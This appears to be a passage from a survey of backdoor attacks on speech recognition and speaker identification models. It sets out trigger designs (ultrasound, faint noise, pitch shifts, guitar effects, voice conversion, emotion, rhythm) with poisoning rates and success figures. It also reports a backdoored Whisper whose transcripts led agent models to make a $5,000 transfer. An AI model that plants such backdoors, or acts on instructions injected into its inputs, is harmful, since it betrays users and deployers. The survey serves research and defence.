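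Later work used the effect for backdoors. Wen and colleagues describe SMA (Silent Manipulator), an attack that relies on the microphone to turn an ultrasonic trigger into a signal the model can learn. Li, Ze and colleagues (2023) attack speaker recognition during enrolment, when a user records the voice that the system will later recognise. They chose enrolment because most backdoor attacks need access to the training data, and ultrasound because the user is nearby then and might notice an audible sound.

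The range and silence of ultrasonic attacks depend on the equipment. Zhang and colleagues object that these attacks work only over short distances and need special loudspeakers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) gives a wider spread of distances for ultrasonic signals in general. Roy's data channel reached 1.5 metres with a 2-watt source, an array of loudspeakers carried voice commands 7.6 metres with 6 watts, and the DolphinAttack team extended its attack's range from 1.7 to 19.8 metres. None of these attacks used a trained backdoor, so the figures show how far the equipment can send a signal, but not how often a model would respond to a trigger.

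Loudspeakers have the same imperfection as microphones. If one loudspeaker plays a voice on an ultrasonic carrier, the squared term in its output can recreate part of the voice in the air, where people can hear it. According to the *Taxonomy*, Roy and colleagues rejected that kind of signal for this reason and used two separate tones instead. A signal above 20 kHz can therefore still produce audible sound, so an attacker would have to test it with listeners in the room at the volume the attack needs.

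A trigger delivered through the microphone's imperfections ends up in the recording at audible frequencies, so someone who replays the file may hear what people in the room could not. It must therefore be faint enough in the recording to get past a dataset checker or an investigator. The 21 kHz tone does not have this weakness, because it stays at 21 kHz in the file.

### Weak signals at audible frequencies

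Zhang and colleagues' 2024 attack adds sound weaker than the background noise. It uses frequencies between 0 and 8 kHz instead of ultrasound, so the trigger survives 16 kHz sampling and any ordinary loudspeaker can play it. The difficulty is finding a very faint sound that a model will still learn.

Their search treats the spectrogram as a picture, which a two-dimensional Fourier transform describes as a sum of striped patterns, from broad bands to fine lines. To test how much models rely on the fine patterns, the researchers gave a ten-word recogniser only the finest 0.5% of all the patterns. This reduced the average peak amplitude of the sound from 0.362 to 0.031. The recogniser still got 46.1% of the words right, compared with 88.9% for the full spectrogram, so models can evidently use detail that adds little to the sound's amplitude.

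To build the trigger, the attacker trains a clean stand-in model and adds each striped pattern to the spectrograms in turn. For a pattern U, the attacker measures the average size of

Z(M) − Z(M + r·v·U)

over all clips, where M is the spectrogram, Z is the model's output before it settles on a label, v is the strength of the pattern and r is randomly +1 or −1. A large value means that the model is sensitive to that pattern. The attacker keeps the most influential 5% or so, gives them small weights and converts the result back into sound. The attacker then adjusts the weights until the trigger seems inaudible.

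The attack can work even when the victim and the attacker use different networks. The attack success rate was at least 93.09% when a trigger designed on one keyword recogniser was used against another. The lowest rate for speaker recognition was 82.19%.

The researchers poisoned 5% of the training clips, shifting the trigger to a random position each time. For attacks over the air, they also simulated the echoes of different rooms. They then played triggered clips at 60 dB in two offices and a flat, with the microphone one to two metres away. The attack succeeded on 80.5% to 90.5% of the clips, compared with 41% to 49.5% without the simulated echoes.

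The attack succeeded less often, 65.5% to 72% of the time, when three people spoke live while a loudspeaker played the trigger. An attacker who also controlled the training reached 73% to 76%, or 63% to 67% with 55 dB of added noise. The paper's headline figure of 81.0% for physical attacks therefore doesn't describe live speech. Unlike the 21 kHz tone, though, this trigger did work while people were talking.

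The evidence that people can't hear the trigger is weaker. The three participants spoke the commands but did not rate what they heard. Zhang and colleagues instead rely on the ratio of trigger power to noise power. This reverses the usual order, so a lower figure means a quieter trigger. The ratio ranged from −10.6 to −30.1 dB in the digital tests with poisoned data, but elsewhere they report a ratio of −3.54 dB.

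At an overall ratio of −3.54 dB, a trigger confined to a narrow band could still be easy to hear. Suppose a room has 40 dB of noise spread evenly up to 8 kHz, and the trigger is a single 1 kHz tone at 36.5 dB. At that pitch, the ear mainly compares the tone with noise in a band roughly 160 Hz wide. The noise in that band is only about 23 dB, so the tone would stand out clearly. Zhang and colleagues say they designed the trigger to stay below the noise at every frequency, which would rule this out, but the overall ratio isn't enough to confirm it.

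They also measured the ratio over a short stretch, such as the first 0.2 seconds, which may not be the loudest part. In one of their experiments, the trigger was probably much stronger in other parts of the clip. For a model that recognises spoken digits, they put the trigger 58.7 dB below the noise, less than one eight-hundredth of its amplitude. They then rounded the recordings to 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible values. A signal that weak would normally be smaller than one step between those values, even if the noise filled the entire range, yet the attack still succeeded 98.07% of the time.

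### Hiding the trigger like a secret message

Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary file. A simple version for audio changes the last binary digit of each value in the recording. With 16-bit audio, this alters a value by at most 1/32,768 of the maximum, which is about 90 dB below the loudest sound the file can hold. Someone listening at a normal volume would be unlikely to notice.

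Wen and colleagues describe a backdoor in which an algorithm hides information in a recording to serve as the trigger. *EmoBack* (2024) describes the triggers used by SilentTrig, an attack on speaker identification, as imperceptible and inspired by steganography. Unlike a tone above 20 kHz, such hidden data can occupy the same frequencies as speech, so a low sampling rate doesn't automatically remove it.

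The recipient of a secret message knows where to look and can read the exact values in the file, but a backdoor trigger has to reach a speech model, which usually receives a spectrogram or mel features. These pool many values together, so a change to the last digits may vanish before the model can learn it. The attacker must then make the hidden signal stronger or design it around the features the model uses. Changing the last digits also cannot work for an over-the-air attack, because a loudspeaker and microphone would replace every value in the file. To show that listeners cannot tell a stronger version from the original, researchers would have to play them both.

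## Can a change of pitch or tone colour serve as the trigger?

The triggers described so far all add a sound to the recording, and the attacker has to keep that sound faint, ordinary or out of hearing range. An attacker who alters the speech itself has no added sound to hide. In *Going in Style*, Koffas and colleagues ask whether a trigger can be "something that the sample is rather than something the sample has". Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction between "perturbation" and "component" triggers.

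A pitch change transforms the recording, S(x), instead of adding a trigger sound to it, x + t. If an attacker raises the pitch of "stop" and "yes" by the same ratio, the altered recordings share no segment of sound, so the model has to detect the effect of the pitch change across different words and voices. Xiong and colleagues point out that some attacks on image classifiers also work this way, such as WaNet, which warps every picture the same way.

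The property the attacker changes must also be rare in clean recordings. No clean clip contains the attacker's beep, but many contain a low voice. If a low voice were the trigger for "left", every clean clip of a deep-voiced speaker saying "stop" would train the model against that association. Koffas and colleagues therefore chose effects unlikely to occur in the dataset.

A transformation is also harder to use on live speech because, as Krčo and colleagues note, the attacker has to convert the speech before it reaches the model. A loudspeaker can add a bark while somebody is talking, but it can't raise the pitch of that person's voice. To attack over the air, the attacker has to play a whole command that software has already altered.

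### Six guitar effects

Koffas and colleagues built their attack, JingleBack, with Pedalboard, a software library from Spotify that imitates guitar effects. They combined those effects into six styles.

| Style | Effects, in the order applied | Likely sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pitch shift up 10 semitones | A much higher voice |
| 1 | Distortion (30 dB) | A rough, overdriven voice |
| 2 | Chorus (10 ms delay) | Several slightly mistimed copies of the voice |
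| 3 | Pitch shift up 10 semitones, distortion (20 dB), chorus (8 ms) | A high, rough, doubled voice |
| 4 | Chorus (15 ms), distortion (20 dB), reverberation | A rough voice in an echoing room |
| 5 | Gain (12 dB), high-pass filter, phaser | A thin voice with a soft sweeping sound |

Only styles 0 and 3 raise the pitch. The others mainly change the tone colour, or timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note.

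The chorus shows how an operation can leave a mark that a model can learn. Koffas and colleagues describe it as the recording plus a delayed copy of itself:

x(t) + α · x(t − d)

Here α is the strength of the copy and d is the delay. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the copy strengthens the original at 100, 200 and 300 Hz, where the two are in step, and weakens it at 50, 150 and 250 Hz, where they are out of step. The chorus therefore multiplies the spectrum of every clip by the same pattern of ripples. In a log-mel spectrogram, the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so the chorus adds roughly the same pattern to every window, at least at low frequencies, where the bands are narrow enough to show the ripples.

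A pitch shift moves energy from one frequency band to another, so the change in each band depends on the voice and isn't a constant pattern.

### The 432 poisoned models

The researchers trained models to recognise 30 words and used "yes" as the target. They tested six styles, correct and false labels, three networks and three poisoning rates of up to 1%, and ran each combination four times. They compared the resulting 432 poisoned models with 12 clean ones.

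The highest attack success rate was 96%. The large convolutional network was the best at recognising clean speech and also the most vulnerable. On clean recordings, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed words and false detections, fell by an average of 0.24 percentage points. But it fell by more than 2 points in 23 models, and by 4.87 points in the worst one.

When the labels were correct, only styles 3 and 5 worked. Koffas and colleagues give the usual explanation that clean-label attacks are harder because the altered clips still resemble clean clips of the target word.

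That doesn't explain why these two styles succeeded. Both combine three effects, but so does style 4, which did worse with correct labels than the pitch shift alone. Koffas and colleagues suspect that the number of effects matters less than how much they change the features the model receives.

Their tests on clean models support this only in part. Style 3 made clean models misclassify about 70% of clips on average, and style 5 made them misclassify 43% to 70%, depending on the network. A model that has trouble recognising "yes" from the word itself should be more likely to learn the effect instead. But style 0 also made clean models misclassify about 70% of clips, and it failed as a clean-label trigger.

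The attack success rate rose as the researchers increased the chorus in style 2 and the gain in style 5, most clearly when the labels were correct. They left the trade-off between attack success and sound quality to future work.

Styles 2 and 5 also worked on speaker identification when 1% of the training data was poisoned and given false labels. On a dataset of five speakers, they succeeded 89.9% and 99.5% of the time. On 240 clips from 24 speakers, the rates were 41.4% and 77.4%. If the researchers divided this dataset as they did the first, 1% of the training data was one or two clips.

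### Pitch boosting and sound masking

The guitar effects make speech sound processed. In *PBSM*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted an alteration that could pass for an ordinary voice. Their attack, "pitch boosting and sound masking", combines a transformation with an added sound. The team developed it further in the 2023 preprint described earlier and in the journal version, *Toward Stealthy Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

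The attacker begins by raising the pitch of the whole clip by five semitones. A semitone is the step between neighbouring keys on a piano. Twelve of them make an octave, which doubles the frequency, so a shift of n semitones multiplies every frequency by

p = 2^(n/12)

Raising a voice by five semitones multiplies its frequencies by a factor p of about 1.33. A pitch of 120 Hz rises to 160 Hz, and the overtones at 240 and 360 Hz rise to 320 and 480 Hz. The overtones are still exact multiples of the pitch, so the result sounds like a voice.

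The formulas in the papers don't match this description. The 2022 algorithm adds 5 to each frequency, which is not a shift of five semitones. The later versions state clearly in prose that the attacker multiplies the frequencies, but their formulas multiply a sum of the transform's values by p, which would change the strength of the sound instead of its pitch.

Multiplying every frequency also changes the tone colour. The resonances of the throat and mouth, which give each vowel its character, rise by a third, as if the speaker's vocal tract were a quarter shorter. In a clip with a 16 kHz sampling rate, everything above about 6 kHz would move past the 8 kHz limit and be lost, including part of the hiss of an "s". The team chose five semitones after attack tests and listening, and warns that larger shifts can distort the speech.

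Next, the attacker uses software to find the loudest segment of the clip by adding up the strength of the sound in each segment. The segment was at least 200 milliseconds long in 2022, and 100 milliseconds in the later versions.

The attacker then inserts a short, high-pitched signal at that point, where the voice should mask it best. The loudest segment falls at a different moment in each clip, so the signal has no fixed position. Finally, the software converts the result back into a waveform, and the attacker gives the clip the target label.

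The papers differ on where the signal goes. The 2022 version puts it just before or just after the loudest segment. The text of the later versions puts it at the loudest segment, but their formula adds the segment's length to its starting position, which would put the signal just after the segment. The position affects how well the voice can hide the signal, because masking is strongest while both sounds are playing. Masking fades within about a fifth of a second after the louder sound stops, and it works only over a much shorter time before the louder sound begins.

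Cai and colleagues argue that raising the voice's pitch makes room for the signal, presumably because it brings the voice closer to the signal in frequency, for example by moving a part of the voice at 3 kHz up to 4 kHz. But most of a vowel's energy is below that, so a sufficiently high and strong signal could still stand out, though none of the 20 volunteers in the 2022 study noticed it.

### How far the pitch has to move

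To measure how much the pitch shift contributes to the attack, Cai and colleagues left out the short signal and tried four sizes of shift. They used the ten-word dataset, poisoned 1% of the clips and attacked an LSTM, the image-recognition network ResNet-18 and two newer speech networks, KWT and EAT. The table shows the attack success rates and the effect of each shift on a 120 Hz voice.

| Trigger | Pitch of a 120 Hz voice | LSTM | ResNet-18 | KWT | EAT |
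|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 semitone | 127 Hz | 5.13% | 33.61% | 38.17% | 37.91% |
| 3 semitones | 143 Hz | 70.61% | 69.70% | 79.08% | 46.17% |
| 5 semitones | 160 Hz | 80.74% | 85.65% | 82.13% | 73.09% |
| 7 semitones | 180 Hz | 86.09% | 89.35% | 83.19% | 81.61% |
| 5 semitones and short signal | 160 Hz | 92.11% | 95.78% | 94.39% | 90.13% |

Larger pitch shifts raise the success rate on every network. A shift of three semitones achieves most of the gain on three of them, but EAT needs a larger shift.

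A one-semitone shift is hard for a model to learn because a single speaker's pitch often moves by more than that within one word, and the dataset contains thousands of speakers. A pitch of 127 Hz is therefore almost no help in predicting the label.

Even 160 Hz is an ordinary pitch for a voice, so high pitch alone can't be the trigger. If it were, people with naturally high voices would set off the backdoor, and accuracy on clean recordings would drop. With the full trigger, that accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points on the ten-word dataset. The models probably also learn other traces of the shift, such as raised resonances, missing high frequencies or small flaws left by the software. Researchers could check this by shifting clips up and then back down, which would restore the pitch but keep many of the flaws.

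### What the short signal adds

Adding the short signal to a five-semitone shift raised the success rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. Results from the 2022 study may explain why the two parts complement each other. When less than 1% of the clips were poisoned, the short signal was almost useless against a network with an LSTM layer, as was a 100-millisecond ultrasonic pulse. The pitch shift worked better there because it affects every window of the clip. On a purely convolutional network, which is good at finding local patterns, the short signal worked better than the pitch shift.

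A model trained on both the pitch shift and the signal comes to depend on both. When Cai and colleagues left the signal out of the test clips, the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 95.78% to 65.04%, compared with 85.65% for a ResNet-18 model trained on the pitch shift alone.

This may explain why the attack weakened over the air. In the 2024 version, the researchers played triggered clips from computer speakers at about the volume of conversation and recorded them on a phone half a metre away. The average success rate was 53%. They blame the phone, which may not have captured the high-pitched signal well. If so, the trigger that reached the model was mostly the pitch shift, and 53% is not far below the 65% that the shift achieved without the signal.

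The attack also worked with correct labels, succeeding 81% of the time on average when 9% of the clips were poisoned. In a dataset of ten equally common words, only 10% of the clips contain the target word, so the attacker has to alter about nine in ten of those. Anyone reviewing the recordings of that word would hear hardly any normal voices.

The 2024 version extends the attack to speaker identification, with success rates of about 95% using 40 speakers from one dataset and 50 from another. The attacker changes a feature of the voice that people also use to recognise a speaker, so anyone who knows the voice has a good chance of noticing.

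### Could a listener miss a five-semitone shift?

A five-semitone shift is a large change of pitch, though Cai and colleagues justify it partly by people's limited ability to hear subtle changes, especially in complex surroundings. In laboratory tests with steady tones, practised listeners can usually hear a frequency difference of less than 1%, or about a sixth of a semitone. Untrained listeners need a larger difference, and a moving voice is harder to judge than a steady tone. But even if these difficulties raised the threshold to 10%, a five-semitone shift, at 33%, would be more than three times as large.

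Listeners can therefore tell a triggered clip from the original. An inattentive listener might miss a shift of one semitone, or about 6%, but at that size the attack succeeded with at most 38% of clips. The researchers tested no smaller shift and kept the poisoning rate at 1%, so a small shift might still work with more poisoned samples. They did not demonstrate a pitch shift that is both too small to hear and reliable as a trigger.

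Whether the clip sounds natural depends on the speaker. A typical man's voice has a pitch of around 120 Hz and a typical woman's around 210 Hz. A rise of five semitones takes the man's voice to 160 Hz, a pitch that plenty of real voices have, and the woman's to 280 Hz, about as high as a child's. A child's voice at 300 Hz would rise to 400 Hz, which would sound strange as almost anyone's normal speaking pitch.

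Listeners could notice the trigger from the resonances even when the pitch is ordinary. Women's resonances are typically 15% to 20% higher than men's, while the shift raises a speaker's resonances by 33%. The man in the example would have the pitch of a high male voice but resonances closer to a child's. Speeded-up recordings of speech have a more extreme version of this sound.

Still, listeners in the 2023 study judged 98% of the triggered clips natural. A friend or colleague of the speaker would be more likely to notice the change.

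### A pitch that wavers

An attacker could also make the pitch rise and fall slowly instead of raising it by a fixed amount. Pitch varies constantly in normal speech, so a small, regular movement might attract less attention. *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, presents such a trigger for speaker recognition and describes it as frequency modulation that imitates natural variations in pitch.

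The attacker applies a slow sine wave to the speech. The wave's frequency rises from 1 Hz to 4 Hz, falls back to 1 Hz and rises again over the length of the clip. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.05% to 99.23% of the time across four networks and two datasets.

This trigger probably doesn't change the pitch. Cai and colleagues say they apply the sine wave by simple multiplication. Multiplying speech by a wave this slow makes the speech alternately louder and quieter, and silences it for an instant each time the wave passes through zero, about five times a second on average. To make the pitch waver, the software would have to stretch and compress the recording slightly in time. If the attack uses multiplication as described, its high success rates are evidence that a model can learn a pattern of loudness, but they don't show that a small change in pitch would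 work.

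## Can a different voice or emotion serve as the trigger?

A pitch shift raises every voice by the same ratio, so a man and a child still sound different. Voice conversion replaces the voice altogether, keeping the words of a recording but rebuilding the speech with another person's timbre. Some programs need only one recording of that person.

In *Fake the Real*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2023) write a converted clip as v(x, t), where x is the original recording and t is a recording of the voice to copy. Suppose an attacker converts clips of "stop" and "yes" with the same t and labels both "left". As with a pitch shift, the change depends on the words and the original speaker, so the trigger differs from clip to clip. But both converted clips have the resonances and tone colour of the same person, and a model can learn to link those with "left".

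Voice conversion gives every poisoned clip the same voice, while pitch shifting leaves the clips with different voices. This probably makes conversion easier for a network to learn. When Cai and colleagues poisoned 1% of the ten-word dataset, a converted voice succeeded as the trigger 92.32% to 99.61% of the time on four networks. A five-semitone pitch shift alone succeeded 73.09% to 85.65% of the time on the same networks.

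### A stranger's voice

Ye and colleagues used a voice converter called FreeVC to change 1% of the training clips to voices from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and gave those clips the target label. The attack succeeded 99.04% and 99.39% of the time on two networks that recognise spoken commands, and 100% and 99.94% of the time on two that identify speakers. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by at most 0.61 percentage points. A trigger that made the same mark in the ten lowest frequencies of every spectrogram succeeded 99.84% to 100% of the time, so using a trigger that differs from clip to clip lowers the success rate very little.

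The researchers tested three trigger voices on the speaker recogniser RawNet3. When they gave the converter a new recording of the trigger voice to copy, the attack still worked on 92.33% to 99.75% of clips. Clips converted to other people's voices activated the backdoor at most 12.13% of the time, and usually less than 2%. Genuine speech from the person whose voice the converter had copied never activated it.

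The trigger seems to be the copied person's voice as FreeVC reproduces it. The traces that the converter leaves in every clip can't be enough on their own, because clips in other converted voices should contain similar traces, yet they mostly fail to activate the backdoor. The person's voice can't be enough either, because their real speech also fails. The backdoor may require both the voice and the traces, or the copy may be poor enough that the model treats it and the real person as two speakers. Copying the same voice with different software would help to settle this, but Ye and colleagues used only FreeVC.

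### Choosing voices that differ

An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model by linking each of several voices to a different word. If two of the voices are similar, the model has to give different labels to clips that sound alike, and one voice may set off the other's backdoor. Cai and colleagues therefore select the voices before converting any clips, in an attack they call VSVC, for "voiceprint selection and voice conversion".

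Their software turns each candidate voice into an x-vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and measures the distance between every pair:

d(i, j) = ‖Sᵢ − Sⱼ‖

Here Sᵢ is the x-vector of voice i. The attacker picks the two voices that are furthest apart, then repeatedly adds the remaining voice that is furthest from those already chosen until there are enough. This greedy search is quick, but it can miss the best overall set because it never reconsiders an earlier choice.

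The table shows attack success rates on the ten-word dataset for one backdoor, three backdoors with randomly chosen voices, and three with selected voices.

| Network | One voice | Three random voices | Three selected voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.61% | 89.10% | 92.77% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.57% | 91.24% | 97.78% |
| KWT | 99.22% | 92.34% | 97.03% |
| EAT | 92.32% | 87.65% | 93.78% |

Selecting the voices raised the success rate by 4 to 7 percentage points. With the selected voices, three backdoors worked about as well as one on ResNet-18 and EAT. Selection also raised accuracy on clean recordings by up to 1.7 points, which suggests that similar trigger voices also cause errors on those recordings. The choice of voice hardly matters for a single backdoor, since each of five voices succeeded more than 91% of the time on every network.

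With correct labels, VSVC succeeded 73% of the time on average when 9% of the clips were poisoned, compared with 81% for the team's pitch-based attack.

### Changing the voice in part of a word

Huang and colleagues convert only some of the sounds in a recorded word into the trigger speaker's voice. A pre-trained speech model turns the recording into a series of vectors, each describing a short stretch of speech. The software sorts these into groups of similar sounds and picks one group. It replaces each vector in that group with an average of the closest-matching vectors from the trigger speaker's recordings. A vocoder then turns the vectors back into sound.

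The software allows at most one group for every 300 milliseconds of speech, so a one-second clip has only two or three groups, and the altered part may be a third or half of the word.

Converting the voice in only part of a clip creates a trigger that is slightly harder to learn than converting the whole clip. It needed 50 more poisoned samples on each of four keyword recognisers, but succeeded about as often, 97.47% to 99.13% of the time. Whether the beginning, middle or end of the word was converted made no significant difference.

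The full attack, Pmeta-TLA, plants several such backdoors together, and for this the attacker must control the training. At each training step, software works out a gradient for each task, which shows how to change the model's weights to do that task better. If the gradient g_k for a backdoor would make the model worse at recognising clean speech, the attacker removes the conflicting part:

g_k − (g_k · g_M ÷ ‖g_M‖²) × g_M

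Here g_M is the gradient for clean speech. With five backdoors, this correction raised the success rate from about 97% to about 99%. The attacker also uses meta-learning, which trains the model on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. With five backdoors, this reduced the number of poisoned samples by 100 on each of the four networks. An attacker who can only add recordings to a dataset gets neither benefit.

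Huang and colleagues describe the altered speech as natural, but they report no listening test. A fully converted clip has a consistent voice, so a listener needs the original to notice that the speaker has changed. When the voice changes partway through a word, listeners can compare the two voices within the clip, though in such a short clip they may miss the change or hear it as a glitch.

### Angry, happy, sad and neutral speech

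Emotion affects several properties of speech, including pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and tone colour. In *EmoAttack*, Yao, Xing and colleagues (2024) used software that changes the emotion of a recording and is meant to preserve the speaker's identity and words. An emotion classifier judged most of their training recordings neutral, so they converted some of the neutral ones to sound angry, happy, sad or surprised and gave them the target label.

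When the trigger was a change of emotion, 50 or 60 converted recordings were enough for a success rate of at least 99.92% on four keyword recognisers and two speaker recognisers. Voice conversion needed 250 to 300 in the same comparison. Of the emotions, anger and happiness needed the fewest recordings to reach a high success rate.

It isn't certain that the models learned the emotion. The emotion classifier detected the intended emotion in only about 74% of the neutral recordings that Yao and colleagues had converted, yet the attack worked on almost all converted recordings. The classifier may have made mistakes, or the models may have learned traces of the conversion software. The researchers did not test the backdoored models on naturally angry speech, or on recordings that had gone through the converter without a change of emotion. Either test would help separate the two explanations.

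*EmoBack* avoids the problem by using recordings of people acting the emotions. The researchers attacked three speaker recognisers. They removed the target speaker's own recordings in the trigger emotion, then relabelled other people's recordings in that emotion as the target's. They also deleted recordings until the trigger emotion made up 5% or 10% of the dataset.

On a dataset of ten English and ten Mandarin speakers, neutral and sad speech worked best as triggers on average, and happy and surprised speech worked worst. With a male English target, for example, the recogniser ECAPA-TDNN classified 82.0% of happy recordings and 94.0% of sad ones as the target. The highest success rate was 98.9%, for neutral Mandarin speech. On a smaller dataset of 24 actors, success rates were lower, and anger and fear worked best.

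These rankings may reflect how easy each emotion was to distinguish from the rest of the data. Yao and colleagues started with mostly neutral speech, so the most intense emotions stood out. In the first *EmoBack* dataset, all five emotions were equally common, and the researchers suspect that the models confused happiness with surprise. A distinctive emotion therefore seems to work best as a trigger, whether or not it is intense. Most speech datasets are largely neutral, so the emotion that is easiest for a model to learn is also one that a listener would notice, for example because several speakers shout the word "left".

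The success of neutral speech as a trigger doesn't show that a subtle emotional trigger works. As the researchers describe their method, all the neutral recordings left in the training data were labeled with the target's name. A system trained this way would identify anyone speaking normally as the target, and its owner would quickly notice. Accuracy on clean recordings stayed at or above 86.4%, but those recordings didn't include the trigger emotion.

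Emotion has a practical advantage over a converted voice because people can change it without software. *EmoBack* describes a suspect who speaks in the trigger emotion on a monitored phone line so that a police system identifies him as somebody else. If the trigger is sadness, a listener hears a real person who sounds sad.

### When the speaker is the trigger

Krčo and colleagues go further by using an unaltered voice as the trigger. In their attack on Whisper, reported in October 2026 and described earlier, Judi Dench's ordinary speech activates the backdoor.

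A transcription model should produce the same text whoever is talking, but it still keeps information about the speaker internally. The attack makes this information more prominent before using it. In the first stage, the attacker trains the model to identify 251 audiobook readers while transcribing them, and minimises

L = L_transcription + 0.3 × L_speaker

where each L measures the errors on one task. In the second stage, the attacker trains the model on the target's speech with false transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people.

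Unlike the backdoor planted by Ye and colleagues, this one activates on genuine speech, presumably because its training data included genuine recordings. Two minutes of Dench's real speech alone gave a success rate of 72.6%, compared with 90.2% when cloned speech was added. The attack reached 97.0% on NVIDIA's transcription model Parakeet. It was less successful with the voices of four other actors, reaching between 49.9% and 67.7% on Whisper.

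With a voice or emotion as the trigger, the attacker doesn't alter any audio at the moment of use, so they don't need a loudspeaker in the room or access to the audio file. But they can't choose when the backdoor activates, since it may do so whenever the target speaks. An investigator has no cleaner original to compare with the recording, and a spectrogram shows only a person talking, so the only sign of the attack is the system's behavior.

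How soon someone notices the attack depends on the output. People would notice immediately if a fixed phrase replaced every sentence. Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to add or remove a "not" in the target's sentences, which is much harder to spot, but this worked in only 35.0% of suitable clips. In 93.2% of the target's transcripts, a third version of the model added an instruction to transfer $5,000. When the researchers gave these transcripts to four language models that could operate a simulated bank account, the models made the transfer 47.9% to 82.3% of the time.

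A backdoor tied to one person's voice can also activate for someone else. The researchers tested Whisper on the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to Naomi Watts's, and the backdoor tied to her voice activated on 10.9% of their clips. The one tied to Michael Sheen's voice hardly ever activated for anyone else. Two versions of the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni were much less selective, producing the fixed phrase for 19.46% and 26.12% of recordings in an unrelated test set. Whisper never produced the phrase on that set, but its word error rate rose from 6.69% to 13.24%, which an attentive owner might notice.

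The attack also depends on the victim using the model as supplied. When the researchers trained the backdoored Whisper further on clean speech, the success rate fell to 2.3% or less, even when the new data didn't include the target. The smaller Qwen model kept more of its backdoor.

### Who would notice the new voice?

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* calls the attack by Ye and colleagues a significant step towards imperceptible attacks because it changes the speaker's identity but keeps the meaning of the speech. But a change of speaker is one of the easiest changes to hear, and friends can recognise each other from a few words on the phone.

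Ye and colleagues played ten people clean recordings and their converted versions. All ten agreed that the content was the same and that nothing sounded abnormal. The researchers didn't ask whether the speaker was the same, so the test supports the claim that the clips sound natural, but not the claim that listeners can't tell them from the originals. The perfect naturalness score that Cai and colleagues report for VSVC has the same limitation.

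A checker who has never heard the speaker can still notice that the same voice recurs across clips. In the clean-label version of VSVC, about nine in ten clips of "left" would be in one voice, although the dataset has thousands of speakers. With false labels and 1% poisoning, that voice would account for about one in eleven clips labelled "left", and the words spoken in those clips would not match the label.

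The problem is worse in speaker recognition, where recordings of the same person are filed together. VoxCeleb1, one of the datasets that Ye and colleagues used, has about 150,000 recordings of 1,251 celebrities, or roughly 120 each. If they used all of it, poisoning 1% of the training data would have put nearly 1,400 recordings in a stranger's voice under the target's name, making up more than nine in ten of the recordings there. Anyone who played a few would notice. An attacker could poison fewer recordings, and Ye and colleagues found that the attack on speaker recognition still worked well at lower rates.

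Software that predicts quality ratings gave the converted clips better scores than the originals, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the conversion improving the sound. An unusually clean voice might also stand out in VoxCeleb1, which consists of interviews and other media recordings, many with background noise.

### Backdoor or impersonation?

A keyword recogniser should ignore who is speaking, so a model that outputs "left" for every clip in one voice has learned a false rule. A speaker recogniser, however, is supposed to respond to the voice. If an attacker converts Bob's speech to Alice's voice and the system answers "Alice", any good forgery could have caused the same mistake without poisoned training data. The attacker would need a backdoor to make the system answer "Alice" to a voice that doesn't sound like hers.

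The most direct way to tell a backdoor from impersonation is to give the triggered recordings to a clean model, as Koffas and colleagues did with their guitar effects. If the attack relies on a backdoor, a clean model should rarely choose the target, though it will often fail to recognise the original speaker after voice conversion. Ye and colleagues report no such test, but their other results make impersonation unlikely. Their trigger voices came from a different dataset from the speakers the models had to identify. Their attack on RawNet3 also succeeded at least 99.94% of the time with each of three target speakers. If the trigger voice was the same each time, as the design of the comparison suggests, it can't have resembled all three. Genuine speech in the trigger voice also never activated the backdoor, as it sometimes should have if the model had found that voice similar to the target's.

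In *EmoBack*, the speaker stays the same, but a strong emotion could still make a recogniser confuse one person with another. If it picked among ten speakers at random, it would name the target about 10% of the time, far below the highest rates in the study. Yao and colleagues don't report how a clean model labels their converted recordings, so readers can't tell how many of the speaker errors came from the conversion.

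Such checks could follow the example of Xiong and colleagues, although their comparison of seven attacks doesn't include voice conversion or emotion. They tested the backdoored model on 1,000 recordings of people other than the target. It misidentified 0.20% of them as the target without the trigger, and 0.10% when the researchers applied their phase filter and then reversed it. Voice conversion is harder to reverse because the software discards the original voice.

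Some attacks combine a backdoor with a natural likeness between two voices. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* extends its clicking sounds to speaker verification, where the customer enrols later and isn't in the training data. The attacker chooses the training speaker whose voice is most like the customer's and links the click to that speaker. The click then makes the attacker's recording look like that speaker to the model, and because the two voices are similar, the recording can pass as the customer's. The success rate reached 90% when the voices were very similar.

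A good forgery of Alice's voice may fool both her colleagues and the system, but if a backdoored system accepts a stranger's voice as Alice's, people who know her would still hear that it isn't her.

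## Can rhythm, speed or changes in loudness serve as the trigger?

An attacker can also change the timing of speech without adding a sound. Rhythm is how long each vowel, consonant and pause lasts compared with the others. Tempo is the overall pace, usually given in syllables per second. Drawing out only the vowel in "stop" changes the word's rhythm, while saying the whole word at half speed changes its tempo.

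Timing appeals to attackers because software can measure pitch and recognise a changed voice. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* that a change in rhythm is harder to detect because the exact length of each syllable is difficult to measure.

### Stretching and squeezing a word

Their attack, Random Spectrogram Rhythm Transformation (RSRT), has four steps. The first is to find the speech in the clip. The software makes a mel spectrogram, calculates the average energy of each frame (the column of values for one window), and keeps the continuous stretch where this average is at least 85% of the clip's maximum.

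The second step changes the number of frames. To stretch the word, the software picks a share γ of the frames at random and adds σ copies of each, so that T frames become

T + γ × σ × T

With σ = 1, a γ of 0.5 makes the word 1.5 times as long, and a γ of 1 makes it twice as long. To squeeze the word, the software takes every φ-th frame, blends it with the next one and deletes that next frame:

new frame = 0.4 × frame + 0.6 × next frame

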